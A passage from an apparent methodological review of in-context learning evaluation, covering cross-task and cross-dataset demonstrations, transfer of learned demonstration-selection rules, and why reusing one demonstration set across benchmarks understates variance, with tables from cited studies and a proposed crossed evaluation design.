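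Researchers have also found an advantage for demonstrations from the test domain in other kinds of model. *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) describes a forecasting model trained on some domains and tested on others. It did best relative to competing models when the demonstrations came from the test domains.

### Demonstrations from a different task

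Chatterjee, Tanwar and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models can Exploit Cross-Task In-context Learning for Data-Scarce Novel Tasks*, paired ten source datasets with five target datasets. Each prompt described both tasks and included one source example, chosen for its similarity to the question. These are the average accuracies over the five targets:

| Model | No demonstration | One from another task | One from the target dataset |
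|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 18.4 | 38.1 | 45.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 47.5 | 56.4 | 65.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.8 | 72.0 | 74.8 |

Much of the smallest model's gain probably came from learning to give a usable answer. Without a demonstration, it scored 4.6% on ARC-Challenge, where choosing a letter at random would score about 25%. GPT-3.5's average gain came entirely from Financial-Phrasebank, where its score rose from 57.5% to an average of 73.4%. Its averages on the other four datasets stayed the same or fell by up to 2 points.

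A borrowed demonstration can also lead the model to answer in the wrong format. When the source task was to label each word's part of speech, Llama 2 13B's score on Financial-Phrasebank fell from 65.4% to 2.2%. In one case, the model answered with a string of part-of-speech tags, although the instruction in the prompt was to choose "negative", "positive" or "neutral". This is better evidence for the role of format than Kojima and colleagues' contrast, because the source task's labels appear in the output.

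Chatterjee and colleagues also report that eight borrowed demonstrations did about as well as eight from the target dataset on four of the five targets. But they picked the best source tasks using earlier results on the target datasets, which favours the borrowed demonstrations.

Newer models often need less help with format. Tang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B random demonstrations from seven other datasets. On four of the five target datasets, its average score stayed within a point of its zero-shot score. On the fifth, a set of medical questions, the average was 2.4 points higher.

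*Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* is a better test of whether reasoning carries over, because even its zero-shot prompts included instructions to reason step by step and specified the final line of the answer. It covers 25 cases of using demonstrations from one dataset on another, across six datasets (GSM8K and five sets of logic problems). The demonstrations were selected with a sentence encoder. The table shows the change from the zero-shot score, in points, for some of these cases.

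| Source → target | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter → LogicalDeduction | +0.3 | +5.3 | +12.3 |
| ProntoQA → LogicalDeduction | +2.0 | +5.7 | +10.3 |
| GSM8K → LogicalDeduction | +0.3 | +2.0 | +8.3 |
| GSM8K → ProofWriter | −6.2 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K → ProntoQA | −6.0 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| ProntoQA → GSM8K | −1.3 | −0.8 | +0.1 |

With this encoder, borrowed demonstrations lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score in 13 of the 25 moves and the 27-billion-parameter model's in about five. The larger model gained most on LogicalDeduction, even when the demonstrations were arithmetic problems, and hardly changed on GSM8K, where it already scored about 93%. The results also depended on how the demonstrations were selected. With demonstrations from LogicalDeduction, the smallest model lost 2.4 points on ProntoQA when the encoder selected them and 27.6 points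 when BM25, the word-matching formula, did.

According to the paper, borrowed demonstrations help because they repair gaps in the model's reasoning, such as a missing step in a chain of deductions. The supporting analysis covers only questions the model got wrong without demonstrations and right with them. It would be useful to also check questions the model got right without demonstrations and wrong with them, since a longer prompt can change many answers in both directions. The main comparison also leaves out the target dataset's own demonstrations, so readers can't tell how much of the possible gain the borrowed ones achieved.

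Demonstrations borrowed from another task fail almost completely when a model has to learn what to do from them. *Similar Is Not Useful* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot control model that retrieves moments from recorded demonstrations. On eight tasks outside its training, the model succeeded in 26.2% of attempts with demonstrations of the right task and 0.6% with demonstrations of a different task.

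### Does a learned selection rule transfer?

A selection rule can transfer to a new dataset even if the demonstrations don't. The rule then selects from the new dataset's own examples, which someone still has to label. Learned rules may not transfer well, because they can reflect quirks of the model and data used to train them. *Dr.ICL* (2023), for example, learns its rule by training a retriever on a language model's scores, as Rubin and colleagues did.

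Lee, Lin and Diao (2026), in *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations*, trained rules for models that accept images. Each rule starts with the nearest neighbour of the test image and adds demonstrations one at a time. In training, its reward is the drop in the model's error after each addition. The researchers trained rules on UTKFace, where the task is to estimate a person's age from a photo, and then used them with other models. These are the average errors in years with four demonstrations, so lower is better:

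| Selection rule | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Phi-3.5-vision | InternVL2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 7.27 | 6.54 | 5.96 | 7.38 |
| Trained with Gemma | 6.27 | 5.58 | 6.05 | 10.62 |
| Trained with Qwen | 6.81 | 5.95 | 6.17 | 9.69 |
| Trained with InternVL2 | 6.01 | 5.77 | 5.06 | 8.87 |

All three learned rules beat nearest neighbours on Gemma and Qwen, so they transferred between those models. All three did worse than nearest neighbours on InternVL2, including the rule trained with it, so poor transfer can't fully explain that result. Gemma and Qwen each did better with another model's rule than with their own, although Lee and colleagues suggest that a rule typically does best on the model it was trained with. Gemma's error was 6.10 years without any demonstrations, and most of the rules left it higher than that, so they only made the demonstrations less harmful.

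Moving a rule to new datasets worked less well. Lee and colleagues took the rule trained on ages and let it choose eight demonstrations from each of four other image datasets. These are the average errors on each dataset's rating scale:

| Dataset | No demonstrations | Nearest neighbours | Rule trained on this dataset | Rule trained on ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA (beauty of photographs) | 1.38 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.18 |
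| SCUT-FBP5500 (attractiveness of faces) | 1.07 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| KonIQ-10k (image quality) | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| KADID-10k (quality of distorted images) | 1.13 | 1.05 | 0.94 | 1.02 |

The age rule beat using no demonstrations on all four datasets but beat nearest neighbours only on KADID-10k. It did especially badly on attractiveness, although that dataset also consists of faces. Lee and colleagues think the rule had learned to pick people of very different ages, which helps a model judge age but may confuse it when it rates attractiveness.

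Training on many tasks may produce a more general rule for choosing demonstrations. *Unified Demonstration Retriever for In-Context Learning* (2023) describes a single retriever for more than 30 tasks and reports that it also works well on unseen datasets. Li and colleagues had less success with a simple predictor trained on other robot tasks. The demonstrations it chose led to success in 71.4% of attempts, compared with 65.7% for similarity search and 77.5% for demonstrations chosen by trials on the task itself. The predictor's success rate was not statistically significantly different from either of the others.

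### A new dataset without a training split

Suppose a new dataset has 200 labelled questions and no training split, and an evaluator wants eight demonstrations. These are the main options and their costs:

| Option | New labels | Extra model calls | Questions left to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use no demonstrations and state the format | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Set aside eight of the questions | 0 | 0 | 192 |
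| Write eight demonstrations by hand | 8 | 0 | 200 |
| Have a model label eight extra questions | 0 | 80 | 200 |
| Borrow eight from another dataset | 0 | 0 | 200 |

Using no demonstrations is reasonable for an instruction-tuned model but risky for a base model. The zero-shot score is worth reporting even if the evaluator chooses another option.

Setting aside eight questions is usually the best way to get demonstrations. At 70% accuracy, this raises the standard error only from 3.24 to 3.31 percentage points. The demonstrations still need the usual check for near-copies of test questions. With a larger dataset, it is worth setting aside enough questions for several demonstration sets. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) excludes the test images from its demonstration pool, then draws ten fixed sets for each shot count and reports how much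 accuracy varies between them.

Choosing the best set of demonstrations takes more labels and more model calls. Li and colleagues ran 600 trials per robot task to estimate which demonstrations were useful, and this took about 8.4 hours on a GPU. Testing ten random sets ten times each took 100 trials and achieved about two-thirds of the gain. For a language model, a trial can be a single call, so labels are more likely to be the main expense.

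Writing demonstrations by hand leaves all 200 questions for scoring, but it takes an expert's time, and the demonstrations may be easier or tidier than the real questions. The expert should work from the labelling instructions, because demonstrations based on the test questions may resemble particular test items.

Having a model label the demonstrations makes sense when the test answers are private but extra unlabelled questions are available. Chatterjee and colleagues labelled eight questions by prompting the model with examples from each of ten other tasks and taking a majority vote, which required 80 calls. Llama 2 7B averaged 48.5% with these labels, 47.6% with correct labels and only 26.9% with labels from zero-shot prompts. GPT-3.5 averaged between 74% and 76% with all three kinds of label, so the zero-shot labels, which need fewer calls, were good enough. *From Cross-Task Examples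 to In-Task Prompts* (2025) extends this approach with a more elaborate way of choosing the source examples.

Borrowing demonstrations takes almost no effort if a public dataset has the same answer format and labels as the new one. But an evaluator has to test the borrowed demonstrations on labelled questions from the new dataset to know whether they help, and eight of those questions would probably make better demonstrations.

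## Does reusing the same demonstrations across tasks show that a method does not depend on them?

Researchers often test a prompting method on several datasets with the same demonstrations. Even if the method beats the baseline on every dataset, the gains may still depend on those demonstrations, because another set might have done worse on all the datasets.

### What reuse rules out

Reuse does stop evaluators from tuning the demonstrations to each task. In the earlier example, picking the best-scoring of 20 equally good sets on 200 questions overstated accuracy by about 6 points. If the evaluator must pick one set for four such tasks, the choice depends on averages over 800 questions, and the overstatement falls to about 3 points. If the evaluator fixes the set before seeing any scores, this bias disappears.

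Demonstrations that happen to resemble the questions in one dataset probably won't resemble those in all four, so gains on all four with the same demonstrations are better evidence for a method than a gain on one.

Gains on every task with the same demonstrations don't show that another set would have done as well, because an unusually good set would also produce gains on every task. For example, a clear closing phrase in the worked solutions could make answers easier to extract on every arithmetic dataset.

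Reusing one set of demonstrations across tasks doesn't show that a method's results are independent of them, because the demonstrations never vary. Testing that claim requires comparing results from at least two sets on the same tasks.

Evaluators can test more demonstration sets by drawing them from the same pool. *TraceLLM* (2026), a study of linking software requirements to related documents, tested five random sets and ran each one five times to allow for random variation in the models' answers. Performance varied by 0.03 to 0.08. Results like these don't show how well demonstrations from another pool would work.

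### Eight worked problems for four benchmarks

In a well-known case of reuse, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022; a different paper from the 2023 study of flipped labels) compared standard prompts, whose demonstrations contained only answers, with prompts whose demonstrations also contained a chain of thought. They used the same eight demonstrations for four sets of arithmetic word problems (GSM8K, SVAMP, ASDiv and MAWPS). A fifth benchmark, AQuA (also called AQUA-RAT), is multiple-choice, so they used four demonstrations from its own training split. The commonsense and symbolic tasks also had their own demonstrations, so the argument from reuse covers only four benchmarks.

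The paper gives two accounts of where the eight demonstrations came from. According to the main text, the researchers wrote them by hand because most of the datasets had only an evaluation split, and they did no prompt engineering. According to an appendix, they generally took eight examples from "the training set" and wrote out the reasoning. The appendix may be describing other tasks, since for two commonsense datasets the researchers did pick training questions at random and write the reasoning themselves.

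The difference matters for anyone repeating the experiment with other demonstrations. If the questions came from a training split, a researcher could draw eight more by the same rule and check that split for near-copies of test questions. If Wei and colleagues made up the questions, the researcher would have to write a new set.

With the eight demonstrations, chain-of-thought prompting raised the accuracy of the largest PaLM model from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, but only from 72.1% to 73.9% on ASDiv. Both results used one set of demonstrations in one order. The 39-point gain on GSM8K is very unlikely to vanish with another reasonable set, but the 1.8-point gain on ASDiv easily could.

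### Seven sets compared

Besides reusing the same demonstrations across tasks, Wei and colleagues tried others with LaMDA, an older Google model with 137 billion parameters. Two other team members independently wrote new reasoning for the same eight questions, and the original annotator wrote a more concise version. The team also drew three random sets of eight short problems, each with at most two steps, from GSM8K's training split, which includes worked solutions.

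They used all seven sets on all four benchmarks. These are the gains over standard prompting in percentage points, calculated from the published accuracies, which are averages over five orders of each set:

| Demonstration set | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A (original) | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 14.7 | 9.1 |
| Annotator B | 9.0 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 15.0 | 9.0 |
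| Annotator C | 11.1 | 8.0 | 8.6 | 16.9 | 11.2 |
| Annotator A, concise | 4.6 | 9.2 | 7.9 | 16.4 | 9.5 |
| GSM8K, first draw | 6.1 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 10.7 | 6.0 |
| GSM8K, second draw | 6.2 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 17.7 | 9.0 |
| GSM8K, third draw | 6.1 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 11.0 | 6.9 |

All 28 gains are positive, which is good evidence that a chain of thought helps LaMDA on these benchmarks with any of these sets. The comparison leaves out AQuA, where LaMDA's accuracy fell from 25.5% to 20.6% with a chain of thought.

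The size of the gain does depend on the demonstrations. The mean gain is almost twice as large with the best set as with the worst. The best set also differs between benchmarks, since the concise set is the worst of the seven on GSM8K and the best on SVAMP. With the concise set, the gain from a chain of thought is twice as large on SVAMP as on GSM8K, but with Annotator B's set it is larger on GSM8K.

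The seven rows vary less than they seem to, because four of the sets share the same eight questions. The three random draws are the best evidence about untried sets. Their mean gains average 7.3 points. Because there are only three draws, the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors on each side, from 3.5 to 11.1 points. The interval is still clearly above zero, but it applies only to sets of short GSM8K problems.

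All seven sets also share one row of baseline scores, 6.5%, 29.5%, 40.1% and 43.2%. A fair baseline for the GSM8K draws would use the same GSM8K questions with the reasoning removed. Without it, those gains may mix the effect of adding reasoning with the effect of changing the questions. If the baseline happened to be low on one benchmark, all seven gains there would be too large, so agreement among them doesn't rule this out.

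Results varied much more with who wrote the reasoning on a task that asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or haven't flipped it. LaMDA scored about 50% with standard prompting, 99.6% with Annotator A's reasoning, 77.5% with B's and 71.4% with C's. Of the three, C's reasoning gave the best results on all four arithmetic benchmarks but the worst on coin flips. In a preliminary test on reversing a list of five items, two members of the team couldn't write demonstrations that worked, while a third wrote some that let the model solve the task perfectly. A method can therefore beat the baseline with every set of demonstrations tested, even though its accuracy depends heavily on which set is used.

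### Why more tasks don't make up for having one set

The gain from a method with a particular demonstration set on a particular task has three parts:

gain = average for the task + effect of the set on all tasks + effect of the set on this task only

Let σₚ be the standard deviation of the set's effect on all tasks, and σₚₜ the standard deviation of its effect on one task only. If the evaluator uses P independent sets on the same T tasks, the variance of the mean gain is

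σₚ²/P + σₚₜ²/(PT)

The formula leaves out noise from the limited number of questions. T appears only in the second term, so adding tasks averages out the effects specific to each task, but only adding demonstration sets reduces the uncertainty from a set being unusually good or bad on every task.

Suppose σₚ is 2 points and σₚₜ is 3 (invented figures). This is how uncertain the mean gain would be under different designs:

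| Design | Runs | Standard deviation of the mean gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One set on 4 tasks | 4 | 2.5 |
| One set on 100 tasks | 100 | 2.0 |
| A new set for each of 4 tasks | 4 | 1.8 |
| Five sets, each on the same 4 tasks | 20 | 1.1 |
| Five new sets for each of 4 tasks | 20 | 0.8 |

Going from 4 tasks to 100 takes 25 times as many runs and barely reduces the uncertainty, while testing five sets on the original four tasks cuts it by more than half. Reusing one set across tasks is also less precise than drawing a new set for each task, for the same reason that redrawing sets for every question improves precision.

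Using the same demonstration sets on every task still has an advantage over drawing new ones, because the evaluator can tell whether a set is weak in general or only on one task. This matters to anyone who plans to use one prompt for many tasks.

The LaMDA table gives a rough idea of realistic values. If the seven sets were independent, σₚ would be about 1.5 points and σₚₜ about 1.6, including some noise from the questions. The mean gain from a single set would then have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, which is small next to the overall average gain of 8.7 but would be a serious problem for a method that gains 2 points.

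*Order Matters* measured the two effects together, for accuracy on one dataset at a time. The standard deviation between random sets ranged from about 1.5 points for Gemma 2 9B to 3.9 for Llama 3 8B. The invented figures combine to √(2² + 3²), or 3.6 points, which is near the top of that range. The study also found that the best order for GSM8K did only about as well as a random order on MATH, and vice versa, so success on one task can be a poor guide to another even when both are mathematical.

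This kind of formula comes from generalizability theory, which *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains in a tutorial on using language models as raters. The theory is used to estimate how far a score would carry over to other conditions that the researcher considers equally acceptable. Some conditions are random, meaning they stand for a larger collection, and others are fixed. In the formula above, the sets are random and the tasks are fixed, so the result covers only those tasks. A claim about new tasks would need another term for how much the gain varies between tasks, and four arithmetic benchmarks provide little evidence about tasks in general.

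### What ordinary error bars leave out

The error bars in most evaluations don't include variation between demonstration sets. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample and calculates how much the score would vary with a different sample. Results on related questions, such as several about one passage, tend to be correlated, and the standard error has to account for this. For one set of Anthropic models' results on DROP, that correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

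Answers that follow the same set of demonstrations also form a group, because that set's strengths and weaknesses affect them all. If an evaluation uses only one set, all its answers are in one group, and no formula can estimate from them how much groups differ.

Suppose the same σₚ and σₚₜ apply to accuracy, and a model that averages 70% answers 1,000 questions on each of four tasks, using the same demonstration set throughout. A 95% interval that accounts only for the sampling of questions would be the score plus or minus 1.4 points. But the choice of set adds a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so the interval would contain the model's true average over sets only about 42% of the time. With 10,000 questions per task, the interval would be narrower and would contain that average only 14% of the time.

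Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found this pattern in real data. Language models acted as judges comparing chatbot answers, and Messing calculated 95% intervals using one judge and one prompt wording. The intervals were reasonably accurate with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time. The experiment varied judges and wording, not demonstrations, but a demonstration set would enter the calculation the same way a wording does.

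Repeating a run with the same demonstrations doesn't show whether the result depends on them. *From Noisy Retrieval to Decision Evidence* gives the compared systems the same eight demonstrations for each question wherever possible, so that no system benefits from a better selection. It reports 81.0% ± 0.2 for its full method on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, but the ± 0.2 covers three runs with the same demonstrations. Not varying them is probably less serious than it would be with one fixed set, because each question gets its own nearest neighbours from the training pool and a single bad set can't affect the whole test. Evaluators could still redraw the training pool to see how much the result changes.

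### How much variation is there in practice?

Gu and colleagues tested whether it was worth varying the hand-picked demonstrations in OLMES. They replaced three of the five demonstrations and ran five base models on three benchmarks. Accuracy changed by 0.8 points on average and by at most 2.6. They also tried small changes to the wording and concluded that averaging over four versions of the prompt was not worth four times the computation.

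These changes are smaller than the typical difference between random sets in *Order Matters*, but two demonstrations stayed the same, and the researchers chose the new ones for quality and label balance. They expect scores to vary more with random sets. The new demonstrations also tended to move all the models' scores in the same direction, lowering all five on ARC-Easy and raising all five on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Such shifts largely cancel out when models are compared with each other, which supports using a fixed set for those comparisons. They might not cancel out in a comparison between two prompting methods, because the new demonstrations might help one method more than the other.

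Messing also found little variation on MMLU. Four ways of wording the prompt gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the average score. But Messing excluded a fifth prompt, which didn't ask for a letter, because the program cut off many of the responses to it. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%.

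*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring rules that mark correct answers wrong. When a language model judged the answers, accuracies and rankings were much more stable. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, also found that the scoring method mattered more than wording or the order of the options. Across 26 zero-shot setups, one model's accuracy on the same questions ranged from 31% to 89%.

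Much of the disagreement is therefore about which prompts count as equally acceptable. Evaluators have to make the same decision about demonstrations. They will find less variation if they allow only carefully checked, label-balanced sets than if they allow any random draw, so they should state which sets they allow before seeing the results.

A small effect on one task doesn't guarantee a small effect on others. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), moving the instruction away from the input made no difference on two reasoning benchmarks but lowered accuracy by 6 to 47 points in all ten tests on AG News and SST-2.

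### A design that can test the claim

To find out whether a method depends on its demonstrations, an evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. Choose the pool and the selection rule, then draw at least five independent sets with different questions.
2. Run every set on every task, using the same test questions each time.
3. Give the method and the baseline the same sets, and change only what the method itself changes.
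4. Record the gain for each combination of set and task.

For chain of thought, the third step means deleting the reasoning from the baseline's demonstrations while keeping the questions, answers and order. A set with clear questions is likely to help both methods, and that shared benefit then disappears from the difference. If accuracy varies between sets by σₘ for the method and σᵦ for the baseline, and the correlation between them is ρ, the standard deviation of the gain between sets is

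√(σₘ² + σᵦ² − 2ρσₘσᵦ)

If each method's score has a standard deviation of 2 points across demonstration sets, and the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.8 when they use the same sets, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Drawing separate sets for the two methods would raise it to 2.8. Miller recommends the same kind of pairing for test questions, and an evaluator can pair both questions and demonstrations at once.

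There is also reason to run each set of demonstrations in several orders, as Wei and colleagues did with LaMDA. *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024) warns that when random factors interact, researchers can mistake the effect of one for that of another. Repeated runs are also useful if the model samples its answers at random. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that in paired comparisons, this randomness typically adds more noise than the choice of questions.

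A crossed design doesn't have to use more model calls. With 10,000 calls per method, an evaluator could ask 2,500 questions on each of four tasks using one set of demonstrations, or 500 questions on each task with each of five sets. Using the earlier invented figures for accuracy, the standard deviation of the average would be 2.5 points with one set and at most 1.5 with five. If results hardly differ between sets, it may be better to use the calls for more questions. Messing recommends a small pilot to check this. For MMLU, the pilot suggested adding questions first, and adding prompts only when the questions ran out.

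### What to report

The average gain should be reported with the spread between sets and the worst result. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) lists similar proposals for evaluations with several wordings, including best- and worst-case scores and quantiles. The worst result is meaningful only if the number of sets is also reported, because a larger collection is more likely to include a very bad one. If the results are normally distributed, the worst of five sets is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 20 is 1.9 below. Parupudi's strictest measure also depends on the number of setups. It counts an answer only if it is correct in all 26, so adding setups can lower the score but never raise it.

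With only five sets, the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors in each direction is too narrow, and the multiplier should be 2.78. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that the usual interval is too narrow even for evaluations with many more data points, up to a few hundred questions.

Suppose five demonstration sets have mean gains of 1.6, 2.5, 3.0, 3.6 and 4.8 points over the same four tasks. The evaluator could report an average gain of 3.1 points, a 95% interval from 1.6 to 4.6, a standard deviation of 1.2 between sets, and a lowest gain of 1.6. The report should also give the gain for each set on each task, because a set that gains 1.6 points on average could still lose points on one task.

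The gain of 4.8 is likely to be an overestimate because it was the largest of those measured, so anyone who wants to use that set should first test it on new questions. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changes when researchers repeat an evaluation under different conditions, especially with a small budget.
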